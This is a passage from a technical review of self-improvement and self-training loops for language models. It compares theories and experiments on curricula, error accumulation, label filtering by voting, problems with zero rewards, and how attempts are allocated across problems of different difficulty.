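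The prompt also changes what the loop trains on. Each question has a single correct integer, so an accepted solution is identical to the entry in the answer key. The loop amounts to ordinary training on the answer-key entries the model can already produce, with no written reasoning to learn from. This is a reasonable test of whether the number of accepted answers matters, but a weaker test of loops such as Zelikman and colleagues', where the model learns from its own reasoning.

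Liu and colleagues interpret the declines as signs that a task was too hard or too easy for the model. The two Llama declines on GSM8K are weak evidence for this, since they correspond to only about four and six of the 1,319 test questions. The lack of any clear gain is better evidence that GSM8K was too hard. At a pass rate of 3%, the smaller Llama model would have had only about 70 accepted answers in its first round, and it improved a great deal on the easier DeepMind exercises. Qwen3-32B's decline on those exercises is less informative, because a model that starts at 98% has almost no room to improve and training can easily make it slightly worse.

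On the DeepMind exercises, three of the models gained more in the second round than in the first. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 1.5, then 4.2, then 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't explain this, because with realistic safety margins it allows gains to grow between rounds only if the model's starting pass rate is below roughly one third. These three models started between 56% and 85%. The cause could be chance or some other kind of feedback.

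The budget had clearer effects. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, starting from 27.52%.

| Questions per round | Attempts per question | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 21.59% | 22.30% | 23.46% |
| 1,200 | 1 | 26.76% | 27.32% | 28.08% |
| 1,800 | 1 | 28.40% | 29.13% | 30.25% |
| 2,400 | 1 | 28.66% | 29.75% | 30.67% |
| 2,400 | 4 | 29.02% | 31.13% | 31.51% |
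| 2,400 | 16 | 30.42% | 31.55% | 32.86% |

The model lost almost six points in the first round when trained with 600 questions and recovered only about two, but it improved in every round with 2,400. Increasing the number of attempts from one to as many as 16 added another 2.2 points by the end. These results fit the theory's claim that the number of accepted answers matters, although many other theories of training would also predict that more data helps.

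### How large should the steps in difficulty be?

Liu and colleagues also ask when a curriculum from easy to hard beats training on a mixture. They divide the questions into L levels of difficulty. The curriculum uses level 1 in the first round, level 2 in the second, and so on, while the comparison loop mixes all levels equally in every round. Both use the same number of questions.

An easy first level gives a weak model more accepted solutions, which raises the guarantee for the next round, but moving up a level then lowers the pass rate. With the numbers from the worked example, a model that starts at 20% on the first level is guaranteed a pass rate of 48% after one round. If the pass rate on the next level is half as high, the model starts that level at 24%, above the threshold of 7.2%. If it is a tenth as high, the model starts at 4.8%, which is below the threshold, and the guarantee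 no longer holds. If the levels barely differ, the curriculum is almost the same as the mixture and has little advantage over it.

Liu and colleagues use two exponents, β' and β, to describe the size of the steps. The pass rate at level i must be between ((i + 1)/i)^β' and ((i + 1)/i)^β times the pass rate at level i + 1. For example, the pass rate at level 1 is at least 1.15 times that at level 2 when β' = 0.2, and at least 1.41 times when β' = 0.5.

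The curriculum provably has the higher guarantee under certain conditions. If the difference between β and β' stays the same, the number of questions needed for this first falls as the steps get larger and then rises without limit, so moderate steps need the fewest questions. The curriculum also needs more questions when the size of the steps is more uncertain.

On the shortest-path task, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest for β' between 0.2 and 0.5. The curriculum generally began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round, for models starting between 35% and 55%. On DeepMind Mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the collection's own easy, medium and hard levels, and varied how strictly the training separated them. A setting of 0 mixed the levels equally in every round, and a setting of 1 used a single level in each round. At 0.8, the first round was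 87% easy questions, with the rest split between the other two levels.

In nine of the ten types of exercise that Liu and colleagues report, the best setting was between these extremes. For sums with several terms, a setting of 0.8 beat the mixture by 17.1 points, and full separation beat it by 10.6. For finding the nearest integer root, a setting of 0.4 gained 2.5 points, while full separation lost 6.6. Full separation worked best only for least common multiples. Some of the other advantages were tiny, such as 0.28 points for place values, with a standard error of 0.73. The ten types probably overstate how much the setting matters in general, because they exclude types on which it made little difference.

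Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, found a similar pattern using GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and let it write out its reasoning. The model attempted each problem eight times, and training used only problems whose number of successes fell within a chosen band. The staged curriculum moved to a harder band when progress levelled off.

| Training method | Mean test accuracy over three runs |
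|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO on all problems | 64.4% |
| Fixed medium band, 3–5 successes out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Easy-to-hard order fixed before training | 65.2% |
| Staged curriculum, at the 2–4 success band | 65.9% |
| Staged curriculum, after moving on to 1–3 successes | 64.1% |

The staged curriculum was better than the fixed medium band in all three runs, and moving to the hardest band reduced accuracy in all three. The differences are small, though, since an advantage of 1.4 points is about 19 test questions. The hardest band also came last, so longer training could partly explain the decline.

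Li and colleagues also provide evidence on the assumption that the levels keep their relative difficulty throughout training. They followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary GRPO run, in which the average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. The order of difficulty was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish, but only 21% of the problems that began in the medium band were still there at the end.

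The ratios between pass rates at different difficulty levels cannot stay fixed as a model keeps improving. If its pass rate on the easiest level is twice that on the hardest, the ratio must fall once the model solves more than half of the hardest questions, because the easy pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The theorem is therefore a more convincing account of early training than of the final rounds.

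### When a small difference separates growth from collapse

In Liu and colleagues' theory, a weak model has too little data, but all of it is correct. Song and Zhu instead let the quality of the data depend on the model. In a supplementary note, they propose

db/dr = η[p(b) − l(b)]

Here b is the model's ability and r is the total amount of training. The function p(b) is the quality of the training data that a pipeline built from the model can produce (not a pass rate), and l(b) is the quality of what the model writes directly. The constant η sets how fast ability changes. Training improves the model when the pipeline's data is better than what the model writes directly, and makes it worse when the data is worse.

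The two qualities may be equal at some ability b*, so training changes nothing there. The effect of training above or below b* depends on which quality rises faster as the model improves.

If data quality rises faster, the model moves away from b*. A model slightly above b* produces data better than its own output and improves, which widens the difference and makes the next gain larger. A model slightly below b* gets worse at an increasing rate. If the distance from b* doubles over a certain amount of training, then after three such periods a model that started one point above or below b* is eight points above or below it. Growth above b* is a runaway in the sense that each gain leads to a larger one, and nothing in this equation stops it.

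If the quality of the model's own output rises faster, the model moves towards b*, improving if it starts below and getting worse if it starts above, and it slows down as it approaches. If the two qualities rise at the same rate, the difference between them never changes, so the model improves or declines steadily from any starting point.

Whether b* attracts or repels therefore depends on the pipeline. Suppose the verifier is perfect, the pool of questions is fixed, and quality means the share of correct answers. All accepted data then has quality 1, while the model's own output has quality b, so the equation becomes db/dr = η(1 − b). Growth slows as b approaches 1, and there is no collapse. For b* to repel, the quality of the accepted data must rise faster than b, for example because a better model writes more useful problems or judges solutions more accurately.

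Song and Zhu mainly address a related question, whether placing a language model on top of another method raises the return on extra computing. They hypothesise that a fixed model cannot do this once the computing budget is large, but say they have not proved it. In Tetris, a search program cleared about 1.4 more lines for each extra unit of search, but only 0.5 more when a language model made the final choice among the program's best moves. Song and Zhu did not measure p(b) or l(b), and none of their experiments trained a model on its own output.

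Song and Zhu link this to self-training through a test on 60 AIME competition problems. One model generated up to 21 answers to each problem, and another selected one of them. When the selector stayed the same and had about 12 or more answers to choose from, its accuracy rose more slowly than that of a majority vote as the generator improved. When the selector grew along with the generator, accuracy rose faster. Song and Zhu suggest that a loop may need both models to improve together to keep growing. But their largest model, used in both roles, came close to majority voting without overtaking it, so they have not yet shown a system in the repelling case.

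### What evidence would distinguish the two accounts?

The two theories could make similar predictions despite their different equations. In Liu and colleagues' formula, x₋ repels and x₊ attracts. An equation like Song and Zhu's could behave in the same way if the two quality curves crossed twice. Finding that weak models collapse and stronger ones improve would therefore fit either theory, so it would be more useful to find out what moves the threshold between collapse and improvement. A third model, from Sun and colleagues' *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2026), ties progress to the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check answers.

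Weak models may fail because they have too few correct solutions, in which case more questions or attempts should help them improve, or because their training data is worse than their ordinary output, in which case more of it should make the decline worse. Researchers could test this by starting several versions of a model just below the apparent threshold and giving them different numbers of questions or attempts. Qwen3-8B got worse with 600 GSM8K questions per round and better with 2,400, which favours the first explanation for loops with a reliable answer key.

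Another test would keep the number of accepted solutions constant by letting weaker models make more attempts until they have as many correct solutions as stronger ones. This would remove Liu and colleagues' feedback, because a better model would no longer have a larger sample. Any remaining acceleration would have to come from better or more useful solutions. Costello and colleagues' loop comes close to this test because it kept the number of training solutions fixed. Its gains shrank, as they would with an attracting point.

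Researchers could also estimate p(b) directly. They would train a separate copy of one fixed model on an equal amount of data from each of several pipelines, built from models of different ability, and compare how much the copies improved. Song and Zhu's repelling case requires the value of the data to rise faster with ability than the quality of the models' own answers does, with both measured on the same scale.

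The two theories also differ on what raises the plateau. In Liu and colleagues' theory, more questions per round raise the upper limit towards 1 − γ. In Song and Zhu's equation, more training brings the model closer to an attracting b*, but only a better pipeline changes b* itself. Testing this difference would take long runs at several budgets. Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests ran for only three rounds, too few to show where each run would level off.

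## Has progress been seen to speed up from round to round?

Most of the loops described so far gained less as the rounds went on. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest report of gains that grew instead. It trained small models on arithmetic, copying and mazes. In its basic loop, the model answers problems slightly harder than those it has trained on. There is no verifier, so its answers become the next training labels whether they are right or wrong. Progress therefore depends on how far beyond its training data the model still answers correctly.

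### From 16 digits to 100

The main task was reverse addition, which writes every number with its last digit first, so 85513 + 68719 = 154232 becomes 31558 + 91786 = 232451. This order suits a model that writes from left to right, because the model can work out each carry before writing the digit that depends on it. In ordinary "forward" addition, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that starts at the last digits.

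Lee and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model on 2 million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 new sums one digit longer than before, then trained on those answers along with all the earlier data. Half the training examples came from the newest batch. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct sum longer than 16 digits. On a copying task, a model trained with the same method started with strings of 10 digits and could copy strings of more than 120 after about 100 rounds.

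This progress is steady by design, since the schedule adds one digit per round. The evidence for acceleration is the model's ability to solve problems beyond the schedule.

### Why the steps could get larger

After each round, Lee and colleagues counted how many lengths beyond the training data the model could solve with over 99% accuracy. In copying and reverse addition, this margin grew roughly linearly with the number of rounds. Late in a run, the model could have labelled several new lengths at once, but the schedule used only one at a time.

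Suppose a model can always label sums up to a tenth longer than the longest in its training data (an invented margin). A model trained on sums of up to 20 digits can then label sums of up to 22, and after training on those it can label sums of up to about 24. Each round multiplies the length by 1.1, so getting from 20 digits to 100 takes 17 rounds, compared with 80 at one digit per round. The growth is exponential because every round uses the whole margin.

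Lee and colleagues don't derive the rate at which the margin grows. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for a related task, in which a one-layer model tracks a value through a series of changes. At each step, the model must find two relevant pieces of the problem among many irrelevant ones. When the problem doubles in length, the share of the model's attention that goes to irrelevant pieces at most doubles. If that share was initially small, the model still gets the right answer, and training at the new length makes the share small again.

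Under their assumptions, Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained up to one length can solve problems twice as long, up to the maximum length the task allows. In their experiment, they gave a model correct answers only for problems of 5 steps, then had it label its own problems of 10, 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect on problems of up to 160 steps. If addition works similarly, but with a factor smaller than two, the margin would be proportional to the longest trained length and would grow linearly under a schedule that adds one digit per round.

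However, the measurements on addition don't establish this. Under the one-digit schedule, length and the number of rounds rise together, so the margin could depend on either. If it depends only on the number of rounds, using the whole margin each round would make length grow quadratically, which is faster than linear growth but slower than exponential.

Whether progress seems to speed up also depends on the scale used to measure it. If mistakes in different digits are independent, getting 99% of 16-digit sums right requires an error rate of about 0.06% per digit, and doing the same for 100-digit sums requires about 0.01%. Doubling the length means halving the error rate. Exponential growth in length could therefore result from the error rate falling by the same percentage in every round, which many people would call steady progress.

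### The faster schedule

Lee and colleagues tested the idea by sampling each round's problems from all the lengths on which the model scored over 99%. On both copying and reverse addition, the model reached long inputs in fewer rounds than under the one-digit schedule.

They also tried a faster schedule on multiplication. The model wrote out its intermediate steps and was first trained on correct examples of up to 5-by-5 digits. Jumping straight to 6-by-6 worked poorly, so the standard schedule introduced 6-by-1 and 1-by-6 problems in one round, 6-by-2 and 2-by-6 in the next, and so on. This schedule took 41 rounds to reach 10-by-10. The faster one added more combinations of lengths per round as training went on, and the model had perfect test accuracy on 10-by-10 problems after 19 rounds.

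The drop from 41 rounds to 19 is large, but part of it comes from removing a slowdown in the standard schedule, which takes six rounds to add the sixth digit and ten to add the tenth. Many growth curves are consistent with this drop, so it isn't evidence of exponential growth in particular.

Pretrained models progressed faster still on reverse addition. Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters reached longer sums in fewer rounds than the 14-million-parameter model, and the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one. It is unclear how much of this is due to size or pretraining, because the Llama models also kept their usual position encoding, which the small model lacked, and Lee and colleagues trained them with low-rank adapters and smaller batches.

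These results depend on conditions that most real tasks don't meet. The difficulty of a sum depends largely on its number of digits, so Lee and colleagues could control exactly how much harder each round would be. They point out that nobody has a comparable measure for mathematics in general or for language. Skill at one length also has to carry over to the next, and it carries over poorly when a model multiplies without writing intermediate steps. They consider the loop infeasible in that case.

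The most serious limitation is that the faster schedule used test accuracy to decide which lengths were safe. Measuring that accuracy requires correct answers to the kind of problem the model is supposed to label by itself. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a practical version would need another way to estimate the safe range. If the estimate is too high, the model trains on bad labels.

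### How errors spread through the same loop

In reverse addition, a model's answers to sums of n + 1 digits were usually less accurate than the n-digit labels it had just trained on. Those answers became the next labels, so errors could build up from round to round until the run failed, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Runs on reverse addition and copying usually avoided this, but runs on harder tasks did not.

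They therefore added two filters, neither of which requires knowing the correct answers. Wrong answers are often too short, because the model drops digits or skips steps, so the length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. Majority voting uses several models trained from different random starting points and keeps an answer only if enough of them agree on it.

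| Task | Initial training range | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward addition | up to 10 digits | deteriorates after a few rounds | over 98% accuracy up to 70 digits (length filter) |
| Multiplication | up to 5-by-5 digits | 13.7% on 6-by-6 after 7 rounds | near-perfect up to 9-by-9 after 31 rounds (both filters) |
| Mazes with longer paths | up to 9 moves | labels degrade and the loop collapses | continues up to 30 moves (voting) |
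| Mazes with more points | up to 30 points | gradual decline | labels stay over 99.7% correct (voting) |

Voting made the labels much more accurate. On 5-by-6 multiplication, five models were right 31% of the time on average, but when at least four of them agreed, their shared answer was right 93.3% of the time. Separately trained models tend to make different mistakes, so they seldom agree on a wrong answer. Voting requires training five models instead of one, but giving a single model five times as much unfiltered data made its results worse than with the original amount.

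In the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked whether each path was valid. This is encouraging for tasks without a verifier, although it relies on the models not sharing the same mistakes. (A later section covers what happens in reasoning and code when they do.)

The forward addition result is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because random sums rarely contain long chains of carries and a model can score well without handling them reliably. Lee and colleagues separately tested models on sums with long carry chains after ten rounds. When a carry ran through all 20 digits, accuracy fell to 80% in forward addition but stayed nearly perfect in reverse addition.

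More self-labelled data can also make a model worse. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits and had each label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums. Models that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums got worse as the number of labels increased.

### Are later rounds more stable?

To test how much error the loop can tolerate, Lee and colleagues corrupted some of the labels in reverse addition, at round 5 in some runs and round 20 in others, and then continued for five more rounds. Accuracy held until corruption passed a certain level, then crashed. The model tolerated more corruption at round 20 than at round 5.

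The type of error also mattered. Dropping digits or changing them by one, as the model tends to do, caused more damage than replacing the answer with a random number of the same length. In another test, the model still performed well when as many as 80% of the labels in the newest batch were replaced with random numbers. Random errors, unlike the model's own mistakes, have no pattern to learn. The model also memorised its mistakes, and its accuracy on sums it had previously mislabelled fell in later rounds.

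The greater tolerance at round 20 fits the growing margin, since a model that is less affected by label errors can take larger steps with less risk. Some of the tolerance may come from dilution, though, because by round 20 the corrupted batch is one of many, and most of the others are correct.

### Follow-up experiments on addition

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the faster schedule. The closest follow-up, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested the one-digit schedule on forward addition, using a model of almost the same size and design. Starting from sums of 3 to 7 digits and using the length filter, the model learned to add nine-digit numbers in the first round but got no further in the next 15.

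Shin and colleagues explain that the model could label nine-digit sums because it already generalised to eight digits. From ten digits on, most of its labels were wrong, and the length filter can't detect a wrong sum that has the right number of digits. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since their model started from a narrower range and had far fewer correct examples. But it shows that the loop can fail at the start if the model's initial margin of generalisation is too small, and that the size of this margin is hard to know in advance.

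They got much further by building the labels for long sums from the answers to shorter sums. To label 1133 + 2244, for example, the model answers 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and a program joins the results into 3377. This fails when a carry crosses from one short sum to the next, so a filter removes those cases. From the same starting models, this method reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

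Joining two addition problems of the longest length solved so far could in principle double that length each round. Shin and colleagues increased the length by only two digits per round, so their experiment doesn't show whether doubling could be sustained.

### Tests on code, reasoning and proofs

As of December 2026, no published work seems to show clear acceleration on tasks without a built-in scale of difficulty. A few results that look like acceleration have other explanations.

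In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short Lua programs and predicted what they would print. Programs it got wrong at least once in four attempts went into the training set, along with the correct output from running them. Each round trained a fresh adapter on all the programs collected so far. These are the average results of four runs on a newly written exam of 2,340 programs.

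| Round | New programs | Total programs | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 8.3% |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 600 | 900 | 13.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 16.7% |

The second round gained far more than the first, but it also added twice as many programs. The third doubled the number again and gained less. Schröder also trained the original model once on 2,100 programs that the model itself had proposed, and it reached 14.6%. The three-round loop scored 2.1 points higher, but that difference was statistically inconclusive, so most of the improvement could come from having more data. Schröder says the experiment does not show that the rate of improvement increases.

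Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested directly for acceleration. A model of the same size saw two examples of a text transformation and had to write a program that performed it, and an exact interpreter checked the result. In one training run, pass@8 rose by 6.4 points and then 2.3 on the easier tasks, and by 3.2 and then 3.9 on the harder ones.

The slight increase on the harder tasks did not recur consistently across four independent training runs, in which Strozzi found that gains slowed down. The sample is small, with only two rounds per run, but scores approaching 100% don't fully explain the slowdown. The original model solved about 47% of the easier tasks, so the first round in the run above closed about 12% of the remaining gap and the second only about 5%.

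Progress also slowed in other loops. In *OptProver* (2026), which applies expert iteration to formal proofs in optimisation, the gain was largest in the first round and shrank in later rounds. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports five rounds of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose and then fell under two standard methods, STaR and ReST-EM. Under a method that collects more of the difficult examples, it kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

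In *UCoder* (2025), performance improved and then fluctuated mildly over six rounds of self-training on code. Smaller models benefited more. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.1 to 13.2 points across benchmarks, while a 32-billion-parameter one gained 3.0 to 4.9. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, larger models improved faster. The different measures may explain this, since sums can always get longer, but a strong model has less room to improve on a fixed benchmark.

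Progress can slow from round to round even on a task with a clear scale of difficulty. Shin and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write chains of text-processing commands. They built the labels from the model's own answers to the individual steps. Over three rounds, the model trained on chains of two, three and four commands. Its accuracy on chains of six rose from 0.6% to about 61% in the first round, then by another 21 percentage points over the next two rounds combined. Part of the first gain came from learning the format, because the original model usually answered a request for several steps with a single command.

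Some reports of exponential gains compare two training methods rather than successive rounds. *h1* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning on progressively longer chains of reasoning. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 10 steps about 11% of the time and 30 steps only 0.1% of the time, so training directly on long chains provides almost no successes to learn from. Training on shorter chains first might raise the success rate per step to 95%, and 30-step chains would then succeed 21% of the time. In the paper's simplified model, the number of samples this saves grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The saving is relative to training on long chains from the start, so it doesn't imply that each round gains more than the one before.

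## Why does progress stop while problems remain unsolved?

A loop can run out of things to learn while much of its problem pool is still unsolved, and a rising average score can hide this. The table shows an invented pool of 1,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem each round. A mixed group is a set of eight attempts that includes both successes and failures, and "later" means after several rounds of training.

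| Pass rate | Problems at start | Problems later | Mixed groups at start | Mixed groups later | Correct solutions at start | Correct solutions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 290 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 150 | 60 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 114 | 28 | 160 | 40 |
| 50% | 200 | 50 | 198 | 50 | 800 | 200 |
| 90% | 100 | 150 | 57 | 85 | 720 | 1,080 |
| 99% | 50 | 400 | 4 | 31 | 396 | 3,168 |
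| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 385 | 199 | 2,088 | 4,493 |

The average pass rate rises from 26% to 56%, but pass rates on the hardest problems barely change. The 300 problems that start with a pass rate of 0.01% get 2,400 attempts per round, which at first produce an average of 0.24 successes. The few that improve do so mainly because of skills learned on other problems.

Easy problems make up a growing share of the accepted solutions used for fine-tuning. Problems with a pass rate of 90% or more supply 53% of the correct solutions at the start and about 95% later. The share from problems with a pass rate of 10% or less falls from 8% to 1%.

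Under group comparison, easy problems mostly drop out because all eight attempts succeed. As the model learns the medium-difficulty problems, few are left at that level, and the number of mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, falls by almost half. More than half of the remaining mixed groups come from problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

Real training runs show a similar pattern. *Knapsack RL* (2025) tracked the share of attempts that provided a training signal, with 256 problems per batch and eight attempts at each. The share stayed above 40% during one phase of training, then fell to about 20% by 1,000 iterations. It is also common for a model to fail every attempt at a problem. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 17,000 mathematics problems released with *DAPO*, and it solved fewer than half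 of them with 32 attempts at each.

### When every attempt fails

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. Several branches run outwards from a central point, and the model gets a list of the connections and must write out the path from the centre to the end of a specified branch. The hard version had ten branches of ten points each, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it. If the model could follow a branch without mistakes, picking one at random would give the right path a tenth of the time, so it probably couldn't trace even one long branch reliably.

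They tried four reinforcement learning methods, three of which address weak or missing rewards. None solved a single hard graph.

| Method | How it works | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Compares attempts by reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | All rewards were zero |
| VinePPO | Scores each step by how much it raises the success rate of fresh continuations | All continuations failed, so all steps scored zero |
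| Rewarding Progress | Scores steps in a similar way, but a separate helper model writes the continuations | The standard helper also failed; stronger helpers gave a signal, but the model's output broke down |
| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | Rewards at least one success among N attempts, to encourage variety | Large penalties for failure made training unstable, and restraining them did not produce learning |

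The model learned the task with all four methods on easier graphs with three branches and paths of three points, where it started with a success rate of about 20%. On the hard graphs, Prakash and Buvanesh trained the two step-scoring methods about five times longer than the others, but this had no effect.

The stronger helpers could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs and gave nonzero scores to about half or more of the steps, but the model still learned nothing useful and often filled its output with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers' solutions were too unlike the model's own, so a step that helped them did not help the model. If so, a nonzero reward helps only when the model can build on the rewarded step.

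Changing the training data did work. When half of the graphs had five branches and paths of five points, ordinary Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs too. Transfer was strong enough that the weaker of the two helpers, trained only on these five-by-five graphs, solved 65% of the ten-by-ten ones.

Other easy graphs didn't help. When the easy graphs had two branches of five points, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten branches. When they had five branches of two points, the model could find the answer by looking up a single connection, so it never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the data. An equal mixture of all four kinds succeeded, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easy problems will help.

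Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the success to reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and then going back to try another. A model with these skills can solve a larger graph by repeating them. Without them, it would have to produce a long correct answer by luck.

### When easier problems get in the way

It's unclear how far this result extends beyond one small model and one puzzle. Some support comes from machine learning engineering, where Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model could not learn a data-science competition task called random-acts-of-pizza when trained on that task alone, but could when trained on two other competition tasks at the same time.

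In mathematics, however, Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set lowered the model's performance on hard ones. They collected 256 problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. After the model trained on these alone, its pass@16 on them was 32.9%. When they added 256 easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time, its pass@16 on the hard problems reached only 23.8%.

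One proposed explanation is ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already gets rewards. Most of the signal comes from problems the model can solve, so the updates favour those problems and may move the model away from what the hard ones require. In a small test with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one when the two were unrelated, but slowed it much less when they were closely related.

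Much of the disagreement could come from how closely the problems are related. All the graph puzzles call for the same procedure, while two mathematics problems may have little in common. The hard sets also differed in whether they gave any training signal. Qu and colleagues had selected problems with no successes, but the original model's pass@16 on them was 7.4% in the later test, so a few were within reach. Ordinary training could build on those rare successes, and the easy problems competed with that signal. In the graph experiment, the hard problems gave no signal for the easy ones to compete with.

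The model scored 57.2% on the 2025 AIME competition when trained with the easy problems and 49.6% without them. A developer who tracked only this benchmark would see an improvement, even though the model had learned less from the hardest training problems.

### Too many easy solutions

A related problem with fine-tuning on accepted solutions is that most of them come from easy questions. *Better, Faster* examined this with about 8,300 medical exam questions that had answer keys but no worked solutions. Each model first learned to reason from 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples, then tried each of the other questions ten times. Most of the correct solutions were for easy questions, and even a 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 questions.

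The comparison covers STaR, which makes one attempt per question, ReST-EM, which makes ten and keeps every correct one, and a rebalanced method called HSIR. The results are average accuracies for three Qwen2.5 models on medical questions and grade-school mathematics.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.45% | 64.31% | 65.06% | 64.82% |
| ReST-EM | 62.45% | 67.15% | 69.02% | 69.73% |
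| HSIR | 62.45% | 69.16% | 70.68% | 71.33% |

HSIR recovers solutions from failed attempts. It searches each one for a step that states the correct answer, cuts the reasoning off there and inserts a marker that ends it. The model then writes its final answer five times, and HSIR adds the correct versions to the training data. Among questions the model had failed on all ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one attempt that HSIR could cut this way. The extra sampling took about a quarter as long as generating complete solutions. HSIR also discards solutions with very repetitive reasoning.

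The repetition filter and the recovered solutions each helped the smallest model. After one round on the medical questions, it scored 41.6% with ReST-EM alone, 42.7% with the filter added, 44.5% with the recovered solutions added, and 45.3% with both. On grade-school mathematics, the filter helped more than the recovered solutions did.

Rebalancing did not stop the gains from shrinking. HSIR gained 6.7 points in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 0.65 in the third. Its lead over ReST-EM was 2.0 points after one round and 1.6 after three, so most of its advantage came in the first round.

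The five-round run in which STaR and ReST-EM eventually declined used only the smallest model and the medical questions. In the first three rounds, ReST-EM raised that model from 38.1% to 45.5%, so its decline came later. The researchers suggest that STaR and ReST-EM overfitted to easy examples. That is plausible, but the repetition filter could also explain why HSIR avoided the decline.

Some of the recovered solutions may also be right only by chance. The medical questions have four options, and a model that wavers between them will often mention the correct one. In one example from the paper, the model hesitates between C and D, and HSIR cuts the reasoning just after the words "perhaps the answer is D". That answer is correct, but the reasoning is hardly better than in the failed attempt.

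HSIR needs an answer key to find where to cut. When the researchers used the model's own majority answer instead, average accuracy after one round was only 0.6 points lower. A later section covers the risks of training on such answers. HSIR can bring some questions the model failed on every attempt into the training data, but it skips those where no attempt mentions the right answer.

### Skipping uninformative problems

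Dynamic sampling, the rule in *DAPO* that fills each batch with mixed groups, needs only the verifier. It takes more computation as fewer problems remain that the model solves only some of the time. In the invented pool, the model has to attempt about 520 problems to fill a batch with 200 mixed groups at the start, and about 1,000 later.

Even so, *DAPO* found that the extra attempts hardly changed total training time. The longest solutions determine how long each step takes, so generating more attempts in parallel adds little time. The model also needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

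*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result for dynamic sampling. After accuracy peaked at around step 75, a model trained with it improved less than one trained without it, and each step required more computing. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct answers to a problem and leave only inferior ones to compare. The rule in *DAPO* wouldn't do this, because it keeps or discards all the answers in a problem's group together, so the cause remains unclear.

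Dynamic sampling makes better use of each update but does not directly expand the set of problems the model can solve. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, it can learn to solve that problem only through skills it picks up elsewhere.

### Spending more attempts on hard problems

A developer can instead keep the total number of attempts the same and divide them unequally. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with two questions and 16 attempts. The easier question gets four attempts and the harder one gets twelve, instead of eight each.

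Suppose the two questions have pass rates of 50% and 5%. The chance of a mixed group rises from 34% to 46% on the harder question and falls from 99% to 88% on the easier one. The expected number of mixed groups stays at about 1.33, but more of them come from the harder question, where the model has more to learn.

*Reinforce-Ada* and *Knapsack RL* both argue for giving problems unequal budgets, and *Reinforce-Ada* notes that developers can combine this with dynamic sampling. AlphaProof's scheduler used the same idea, giving a problem a larger search budget after each failure. The only extra information needed is an estimate of each problem's difficulty, which past attempts provide.

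Making more attempts per problem lets the model solve more problems, but only those it was already close to solving. A problem with a 1% pass rate needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 0.01%, it needs about 6,900, and if the model has no way to solve a problem, more attempts won't help.

### Adjusting the difficulty

Some environments can generate the same kind of problem at many levels of difficulty, along with the answers. In the graph puzzles, the number and length of the branches determine the difficulty. Prakash and Buvanesh also point to Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks with adjustable settings, in which training from easy to hard speeds up learning.

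Such environments need a program that can generate problems and check answers, and a person who knows which settings make the task harder, but they don't need worked solutions. They can considerably expand the range of problems a model can solve. For example, training on five-by-five graphs made ten-by-ten graphs solvable for a model whose success rate on them had started at zero.

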